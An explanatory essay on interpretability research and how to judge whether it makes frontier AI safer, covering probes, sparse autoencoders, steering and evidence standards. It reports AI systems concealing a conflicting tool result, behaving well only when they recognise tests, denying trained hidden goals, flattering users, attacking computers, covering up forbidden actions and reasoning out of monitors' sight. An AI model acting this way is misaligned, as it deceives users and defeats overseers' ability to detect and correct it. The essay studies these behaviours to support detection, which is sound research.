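# Can interpretability research make frontier AI models safer, and what would count as evidence?

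## What interpretability researchers look at inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Its main subject today is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The need for it comes from how companies build these models. Engineers decide what each line of ordinary software does, but the developers of a language model write a training procedure, run it over enormous amounts of text, and get back billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the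 news site Axios.

Neural networks can learn strange methods during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method built from Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers discovered this only after training, by analyzing the network's internal computations.

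Researchers have studied the insides of neural networks since the 1980s. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs, grew largely out of work on image models in the late 2010s. Researchers applied it to language models soon after.

### One sentence through a language model

Take an unfinished sentence: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a smallish open model from Meta. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the numbers above "is" can pick up something from "Dallas". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and much of a model's recall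 of facts seems to happen there. Both parts add their results to whatever was there before:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer for each token of text it processes. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has about four thousand numbers. Because each layer adds to a running total, researchers can split an activation into the contributions of the parts of the model that added to it. The model computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed once training ends.

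After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" should have one of the highest probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Developers set a model's weights in two phases of training. In pretraining, they feed the model a vast body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that people or automatic graders score highly. Neither phase specifies how the model should find the capital of Texas, or guarantees that its answer will match the information inside it.

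### Testing from outside and looking inside

The two can differ even for a very simple falsehood. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer only "true" or "false". One prompt described the model as an honest assistant, another didn't mention honesty, and a third described a dishonest assistant that must always deceive. On plain affirmative statements like the Tokyo one, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 97% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive prompt.

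Calling the model's answer of "False" about Tokyo a lie requires showing that the model "believes" otherwise. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the philosophical questions about applying that word to a machine. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, and accepts any one of three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain the fact, for example in a tool's output. The model may give the true answer once the experimenter removes whatever was pushing it to say something else. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to absorb the fact. The Tokyo case meets the second criterion, because the model usually answers correctly when it isn't told to deceive.

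That check is a black-box method, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before answering. Black-box testers can reword a question, drop an instruction, or run the same prompt a thousand times. They can also ask the model whether its last answer was correct, which is the simplest lie detector in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). A white-box method reads or changes the model's activations or weights, so it requires access to them. A company has that access for its own models, and anyone has it for an open model like Llama, but outsiders lack it for most commercial systems.

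The black-box check is enough for the Tokyo example. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed a harder case, using two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and a reader cannot tell them apart by the visible answer. A classifier working on the activations could. The example shows only that the denial itself does not reveal whether the model is lying; a tester might still have caught the lying model by asking other questions in other conversations.

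### Five instruments on one falsehood

Researchers look inside a model for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. They look for features because examining single neurons works badly. A neuron is one unit of an MLP and outputs one number, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed combination of positive and negative amounts across all four thousand numbers in an activation. How far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and most of the tools below rely on it.

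The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they have already labelled true or false, save the activations, and fit this formula to the labels:

P(true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe, which works best on the middle layers of a small Llama model. On the Tokyo prompt, a good truth probe would return a high number, such as 0.95, for a statement the model is about to call false. That mismatch would be the warning sign.

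What a probe detects depends on the labels used to train it. Long and colleagues trained their probes to predict the word the model would output under each kind of instruction. When the model is told to deceive, a successful probe returns "False" for the true statement about Tokyo, which predicts the model's answer but doesn't identify it as a lie.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

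x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c + error

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f measures how active that direction is, and c is a constant offset. For any one activation, nearly all the f's are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty, λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|), where a larger λ leaves fewer f's nonzero but makes the reconstruction worse. The dictionary that Long and colleagues used for Llama has about 128,000 directions per layer, roughly thirty times the number of entries in the activation. The directions come unlabelled, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label.

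For the Tokyo prompt, an SAE would return a short list of active features, perhaps one for Japanese cities and another for instructions to deceive. When Long and colleagues compared honest and deceptive prompts on a set of miscellaneous claims, they found a few features that turned on or off almost completely depending on the instruction. One at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the honest instruction, and the most responsive features at layer 32 were strongly active under the deceptive one. They call these features "deception-associated", and the evidence supports little more than an association. The prompts differed in their wording as well as in the answers they produced, so such a feature could be responding to the lie, the instruction to lie, or little more than the word "dishonest".

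A steering vector intervenes where the probe and the SAE only read. It is a direction added to or subtracted from the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations from examples of the desired behaviour and subtract the average from examples of the undesired behaviour. In the Tokyo example, v would be the honest-prompt average minus the deceptive-prompt average. The experimenter adds it at a middle layer, leaving the instruction to lie in the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes to "True". This method produces a changed answer rather than a description. Barez and colleagues report that the same method, applied to requests that a model refuses and requests that it accepts, gives a vector that strongly changes how often the model refuses.

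To trace how one step leads to the next, which none of these tools does, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Dallas sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. Then they drew a graph of which features influenced which others on that sentence, with extra nodes for whatever the stand-in failed to reproduce. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and features for "capital" lead to features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes lead to features that make it more likely to say "Austin", and there is also a more direct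 route. A graph of the Tokyo answer should show where the fact about Japan meets the instruction to deceive, and which has more influence on the final word.

The newest of the five, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces ordinary prose. It consists of two models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. In the Tokyo example, the text would ideally mention a true statement and a demand for a false answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried their NLA on a messier real case from pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict.

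This is an imperfect example of lying, since 491 was correct and the reply concealed the tool's result. The NLA text mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the answer appeared. The researchers inferred that the model had detected the discrepancy at that point but had not planned to deceive. They then drew a graph of the kind Lindsey and colleagues use, in which a feature for "ends in 91", computed while the model was reading the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool. The NLA text was quick to read but contained some invented details, as it often does. The graph took more work and supplied a possible mechanism.

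### Information present, information used, behaviour changed

Suppose the truth probe returns 0.95 on the Tokyo statement. This is good evidence that the activation contains information about the statement's truth in a form that a simple formula can extract, but it isn't yet evidence that the model uses that information to choose its answer. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. The probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany truth, such as familiar wording. The information may also be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may not use it. And a sufficiently complicated probe can compute the result itself instead of extracting it from the activation. One way to check for this last error is to retrain the probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, the original score is little evidence about the model.

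To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. They can delete it, by removing from the activation whatever lies along the probe's direction:

x′ = x − ((x · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then gets worse at questions that depend on the deleted property, it was relying on something in that direction. If its performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information somewhere else. Erasure is also often imperfect and can remove other information.

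Swapping features is more persuasive than deleting them. Using the Dallas sentence again, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if the Texas features were by-products with no effect on the answer. They also ran this test on Claude itself, whereas the graph had described only the stand-in model.

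Reliably changing a model's behaviour is different from understanding it, and researchers may manage either without the other. A steering vector may work by shifting several features at once, or through some route the experimenter never intended, so its success explains little about the mechanism. A correct account of a mechanism may also give poor control, for instance because other parts of the network compensate when one is disabled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found limited control when they studied a rhyming couplet that Claude was going to end with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's text to say "mouse", converted the difference into a steering vector and added it to the model's activations. The ending changed about half the time, sometimes into nonsense. This is decent evidence that Claude had a plan for the rhyme and was using it, but the method is too unreliable for controlling what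 Claude writes.

How much of this a researcher needs depends on the task. A lie detector needs only a signal that reliably appears when the model says something false, whether or not the model uses that signal. Barez and colleagues accept probes for this kind of early detection, but they list using a probe's results to judge whether a model is safe as an inappropriate use.

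## The claim and the premises it rests on

People who say that interpretability will make AI safer may mean different things. The most modest claim is that it helps developers find problems in a model, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to lie. Some add that it helps developers fix those problems, or prevent them by controlling what a model learns in training. A much stronger claim is that it could show that a model is safe, so developers could rule out dangerous behaviour rather than merely fail to find it. Some people also expect it to make models more capable.

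These claims need different evidence. If a probe detects a model lying about Tokyo, that is some evidence that interpretability can find problems, but almost no evidence that it can show a model is safe.

### Who claims what

The best-known case for the field comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argues that interpretability will help developers both find and fix problems in their models, and he compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. They would then train the model to correct what they found and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after prescribing a drug.

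Amodei doubts that testing a model from outside could reliably reveal deception, because a tester can't trust a deceptive model's behaviour. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also thought in 2025 that the lack of solid real-world evidence had polarised the debate about AI risk. Because nobody could detect deceptive thinking inside a model, he argued, people had to rely on theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable.

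In places the essay comes close to the claim about showing safety. Testers find jailbreaks one at a time, and Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all of them systematically. Anthropic also hopes to use interpretability to win business in industries such as mortgage lending, where the law requires companies to explain some decisions.

The essay gives Anthropic's goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was slower, as he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so on his own estimates this MRI might come years after the models that most need it. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. This is one of his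 reasons for supporting export controls on chips, which he hopes would give interpretability more time.

The 2027 goal is hard to score. The essay doesn't define "reliably", and nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can say what fraction of them a set of tools detects. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that rough measure, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Amodei still thought each advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model's problems.

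The interpretability company Goodfire makes the broadest claim. It describes its mission as building "safe and powerful AI—not by scaling alone" but by understanding it. Scaling means improving models by using more parameters, data and computing power. Goodfire wants people to be able to debug and reshape AI as they do software.

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had only a vague impression that something was off. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of Goodfire thinks that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a specific change in the model. This is speculation about tools that OpenAI didn't have, but someone could test the claim on the next bad update. Ho also wants to edit what a model has learned and control what it learns in the first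 place, which Goodfire calls intentional design.

Ho bases some of the argument for interpretability's wider benefits on its use in science. Goodfire found it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. If models like this have learned biology that people don't know, interpretability might extract it. That would be valuable, but it would teach biologists something without making the model more capable, so it supports the capability claim less than it may seem to. Ho accepts that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

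Anthropic and Goodfire both have a commercial interest in these claims, and other companies' interest is growing. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This is evidence that a major developer wants help from interpretability researchers, but not that the tools work.

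Researchers at the big laboratories tend to describe their aims more narrowly. Anthropic says its interpretability team wants to identify problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose written reasoning differs from what it is doing. Neel Nanda, a founder of mechanistic interpretability now at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

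### Five premises

The full argument, from research on a model's internals to a safer released model, has five premises:

1. Models represent safety-relevant properties internally, for example whether a statement is false or whether a conversation is a test.
2. Interpretability tools recover those properties accurately in frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.
3. The tools give developers information or control that black-box methods don't give at equal cost.
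4. This advantage survives further training and the move to more capable models.
5. Developers act on what they learn, and the model they release is safer as a result.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a company builds a lie detector for an AI agent that writes software. Premise 1 fails if nothing inside the agent distinguishes its lies from its honest reports. Premise 2 fails if such a difference exists but the detector has learned to respond to apologetic wording instead. Premise 3 fails if the detector works perfectly but a second model that reads the agent's logs catches the same lies for less money. Premise 4 fails if the company trains the agent until the alarms stop and the agent learns to lie in a way the detector misses. Premise 5 fails if the detector sounds an alarm a week before launch and the company launches anyway.

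That last premise depends largely on the companies. In 2025, Amodei argued against a law that would make developers scan their models, because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what the law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

The four claims about interpretability don't all need the same premises:

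| Premise | Finding problems | Fixing or preventing them | Showing that a model is safe | Making models more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models represent the property | Yes, for the problem in question | Yes, for the behaviour developers want to change | Yes, for every dangerous property | No |
| 2. Tools recover it accurately | Enough to give a lead worth checking | Enough to change the right thing | Almost completely | Yes, but for skills instead of dangers |
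| 3. Tools beat the alternative | Yes, compared with testing from outside | Yes, compared with better training data | Yes, though cost matters less | Yes, compared with more scaling |
| 4. The advantage lasts | Only if developers reuse the tool | Yes | Yes, including against a model that has learned to hide things | Yes, or each new model needs the work again |
| 5. Developers act and the model is safer | Yes | Yes | No, the demonstration holds whether or not anyone acts on it | No |

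Finding problems is the least demanding of the safety claims, because someone can check a lead by other means. If a feature suggests that a model has a hidden goal, an investigator can look for that goal in the training data or in the model's behaviour. A false lead wastes some time, but a true one is useful even if the tools missed nearly everything else. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because missing a single hidden goal makes the conclusion wrong. Tools that recover 3% of a model's concepts could therefore be very helpful to an investigator but nearly useless for certifying the model as safe.

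*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case in which partial understanding of a model was enough to make alignment tests more informative. Anthropic's usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misbehaviour in 0% of cases, but the model often recognised that it was being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete account of what was happening inside the model. The result left open how to correct the misbehaviour.

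The capability claim is separate from the three safety claims. Developers might use interpretability to make a model better at mathematics without learning anything about whether it lies, so a higher mathematics score wouldn't support any of the safety claims. It might count slightly against them, because a more capable model can do more damage if its goals are bad.

### Premise 1 and the search for deception

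Premise 1 needs defending, even though it can seem obvious. If a model deceives someone, something inside it must have produced the deception, but that cause may not have a form that researchers could search for with any tool.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains the difficulty by distinguishing two levels of description. The intentional level covers what a system believes, wants or is trying to do, and the algorithmic level covers the steps by which it computes its output. Interpretability tools work at the algorithmic level, but calling a system deceptive describes it at the intentional level, so a deception detector has to translate one into the other.

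Some descriptions of a model's state translate easily into descriptions of its activations. In models with a direction that reliably triggers refusals, for example, "the model has decided to refuse" corresponds fairly well to "the activation extends far along this direction". The essay criticizes much interpretability research for assuming that every important state will translate as easily as refusal does.

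Strategic deception looks much less like a single state, because it depends on what the model believes about the world and about other people's beliefs. A strategic deceiver would act differently if the situation changed, for instance if it came to believe someone was checking its work. A model trained to always say that the sky is green isn't strategically deceptive, and neither is one that flatters everybody by habit.

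The essay suggests studying the abilities that strategic deception requires. A deceptive model needs some understanding of its surroundings, its own situation and what the user believes. It also has to pursue a goal over time and, if developers are reading its reasoning, hide part of that reasoning. Each ability might be readable from the model's activations. But honest models need most of these abilities too. A good tutor, for example, has to keep track of what a student wrongly believes. A detector that responded to any one ability would therefore raise constant false alarms, so it would have to recognise the right combination instead.

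The translation can also fail in other ways. A model may represent the same fact in several slightly different ways and switch between them depending on the wording of the question, so a detector built around one would miss the rest. In the worst case, there is no separate part to find. The essay describes a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The program "knows" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the whole search rather than in any single fact about the algorithm. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle similarly described a visitor who tours a university's buildings and then asks where the university is. Looking for the deception circuit might be the same kind of mistake.

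The chess example isn't entirely discouraging, because a typical program has a score for each move when its search ends, and an observer could read those scores without understanding how the program arrived at them. A language model must also settle on an output, so an observer may be able to read the result of a complicated hidden process without understanding the process itself. However, that result might be only the word the model is about to produce, and predicting a false answer, as the probes trained by Long and colleagues do, isn't enough to identify a lie.

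One reply to the whole objection is that researchers can look for cases where a model asserts something it represents as false, rather than for deception in general. If the model's belief can be read from its internals, as seems likely for at least some simple facts, a detector can compare it with what the model says. This would separate lies from honest mistakes, because a mistaken model believes its own statement. Developers rarely want a model to lie to its users at all, so they could act on a detected lie without first working out whether it was part of a larger plan.

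This is a good reply, but it works better for some statements than for others. "Tokyo is in Japan" is a fixed fact that appears many times in training data, but a model has to work out on the spot whether "This program has no security flaws" is true, so there is much less reason to expect a ready-made signal of its truth. The detector would also miss deception that involves no false statement. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, 491, and left out that its tool had returned 492, it asserted nothing false about the sum. A model may also tell users what they want to hear without representing it as either true or false, which is closer to bullshitting than to lying.

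Even if a deception detector worked, it would be hard to confirm that it did. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to test one, meaning cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A trained probe avoids some of the difficulty of understanding the mechanism, because it needs only labelled examples and no theory of how deception works. But someone still has to label the examples, and deciding that a model lied requires judging what it believed.

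So premise 1 looks sound for some narrow properties, including refusal and the truth of simple statements, but unsettled for strategic deception. This is enough for the claim about finding problems, since a detector of plain lies would be useful even if it missed subtler deception. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs more, because strategic deception is what they most need to rule out.

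### Two leading teams revise their aims

Mechanistic interpretability began with a broader aim than catching lies. A 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the aim as reverse-engineering a model's computations in detail, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The hope was to explain known safety problems and perhaps to anticipate those of models not yet built. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from full reverse-engineering as their main goal.

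On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had changed direction and now tries to solve problems that matter directly for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some of their reasons are encouraging. Recent models show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as evaluation awareness and hints of scheming, so researchers can study it directly instead of speculating. They can also train a hidden goal into a model and test whether their tools find it.

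The other reasons are disappointments with their own work and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, which is much more complicated than the single pass through the network that produces the word "Austin".

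Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. They now think it was a mistake to judge progress this way, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more from testing their prediction that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. For the most part, the classifiers didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it now measures most of its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal.

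Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on safety problems in modern models. They don't say that it is impossible or that everyone should stop. Their argument depends partly on timing. They want results within about ten years, and especially value work that produces them in two to five, because powerful AI might arrive that soon. Someone who expects it much later has less reason to hurry. One objection is that major discoveries often come from people who follow their curiosity and can't predict how their discoveries will be used. The team agrees that curiosity can be very effective but sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real.

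Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team on 3 December 2026. The team's main programme had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including on how training shapes a model's later behaviour.

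Lindsey's reasons have more to do with rising demand than with disappointment. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating such an incident often requires working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. In April 2025 Amodei said that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Twenty months later, Anthropic needs interpretability researchers to help explain real incidents.

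The other main reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Developers currently learn a lot by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This matters for premise 3, which compares interpretability with black-box methods. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a probe that adds little today could add a lot next year without becoming any more accurate, so it could still be too unreliable to depend on.

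Both teams have in effect given up some of the ambition needed to show that a model is safe, and now concentrate on finding problems and understanding their causes. Not everyone thinks this was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that concepts share neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models too, including models with trillions of parameters.

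Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Commenting on Goodfire's recent work on neurons, testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished architectures. If the hypothesis is right, premise 2 becomes much easier to satisfy, and full reverse-engineering looks less hopeless than Nanda and colleagues believed. The question about deception would still be open, because a researcher might know what every neuron does and be unable to say which combination of them amounts to a plan to deceive.

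## What would count as evidence

Someone who already expects interpretability to make AI safer can find support in almost any result, because they can count a tool's success as progress and attribute its failure to the field being young. Nanda and colleagues made a milder version of this mistake with their scores for sparse autoencoders. The best protection is to decide which results would count as evidence, and how much, before looking at them.

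In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda distinguishes two ways research can go wrong. An insight may be false, because researchers easily fool themselves, or it may be true but useless. A developer who acts on a false explanation could make a model worse, and a true explanation of something harmless wouldn't make it safer.

### From a plausible explanation to a safer model

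Suppose a company's AI agent writes software and sometimes reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. A researcher there trains a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations and finds a feature that is active during many false reports. After reading twenty of these reports, the researcher labels the feature "claiming work that wasn't done".

This is a plausible explanation, the weakest kind of evidence. It rules out little beyond the possibility that the feature is unrelated to those passages. The feature could be responding to the word "tests", to long sessions, or to an error message earlier in the log. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of very small language models, points out that a sceptical reader can't distinguish a researcher who has found a mechanism from one who has "fit a story to noise". Its remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that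 nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses them. Three of the study's most useful results came from claims that clearly missed their thresholds. One was that, late in training, a common shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates that correlated negatively with the measured effects.

Intervening on the feature gives better evidence. Suppose the researcher suppresses it, and false reports fall from 30% of sessions to 12%. The feature then probably influences the reports. But suppressing it may have made the agent terser, or damaged it more generally, so that it makes fewer claims of any kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, recommends comparing the result with the effect of a direction fitted to shuffled labels. If suppressing that meaningless direction reduces false reports just as much, the original feature's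 label does not explain the drop. The paper also warns against trying different estimation methods until one works, because a success found that way is not evidence.

Even a well-controlled intervention supports a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold. For the software agent, one would be that no other part of the network compensates when the feature is off. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a section stating such assumptions in ten interpretability papers and found none. A second check of 30 papers by two human coders gave broadly the same result, though some exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that an experiment may confirm that suppressing a feature changes the behaviour even though several different mechanisms would have predicted that change. They want researchers to list their assumptions,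 test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

Hedging doesn't remove this obligation. In a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), annotators sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by whether they concerned an association, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They put "may encode" in the same category as "encodes", though with less confidence. This seems fair, since readers tend to remember a claim and forget the "may".

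An explanation is more credible when it correctly predicts new cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, about a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because the code adds the second number to a random whole number from 0 to 9. If the names "max" and "min" caused the error, neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, and in 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

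Karvonen and colleagues built a test from thousands of such cases, drawn from real conversations. An AI agent reads a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the change moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved it by at most 15. Success on new cases shows that an explanation does more than fit the examples that suggested it, but a careful reader of the transcript might have made the same predictions without it. The researchers therefore compared agents that had interpretability tools with agents that saw only the transcript, and none of the three tools they tried helped.

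Beating strong baselines on a safety task shows more directly whether interpretability is needed. The software company could test whether its feature catches false reports that a second model reading the agent's logs would miss. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Even if an interpretability method wins, the task may not resemble the problem developers face.

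For Orgad and colleagues, the purpose of an insight is to change a decision outside interpretability research. Saying that an insight "could inform safety research" is too vague to qualify. If the software company postpones its launch because of the detector, that shows someone relied on the tool when something was at stake. It doesn't show that the decision was right, since a false alarm can also delay a launch. Companies may also exaggerate the influence of evidence that agreed with their plans. An easy check would be for the people in charge to write down their decision before and after seeing the interpretability results.

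The strongest evidence would be a measured improvement in the released model. The company could give a repaired agent to a random half of its customers and the old agent to the rest, then count false reports in each group. Fewer false reports from the repaired agent would show that the repair worked, unless the agent had merely learned to make them harder to detect. To credit interpretability, the company would also need to test a version that its engineers had repaired without the interpretability tool, and it may not want to pay for a second repair.

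This order ranks results by how directly they bear on safety, and a project can reach a later stage without passing the earlier ones. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful even with little explanation. A complete and correct explanation might also never affect a decision.

### Measuring added value

Added value is how much better people do a safety task with interpretability than with the best alternative:

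added value = success rate with the tool − success rate with the best alternative

Both groups need equal time, computing power and access to the model. Time should include the hours spent preparing the tool. If the interpretability group uses computing power to train a sparse autoencoder, the other group should get the same amount for more questions and samples. A group with the model's weights can also fine-tune the model, so if only the interpretability group has them, the comparison measures the combined value of the access and the tool.

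Researchers usually spend longer tuning their own method than the alternatives they compare it with, which biases the comparison in its favor. But if they try ten alternatives on a small test and keep the highest score, that score is partly luck, which makes their method look worse than it is. They can avoid both problems by choosing and tuning everything on one set of models and running the comparison on another.

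Suppose, in another invented example, that auditors look for a hidden goal in a model. They succeed in 24 of 40 trials with a tool and in 18 of 40 without it. The success rates are 60% and 45%, so the estimated added value is 15 percentage points. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −7 to +37. The tool might make auditors slightly worse, or it might nearly double their success rate. This study settles little, and a headline announcing that the tool "helped auditors find a third more hidden goals" would be accurate about the sample and misleading about the tool. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, researchers would need roughly 170 trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

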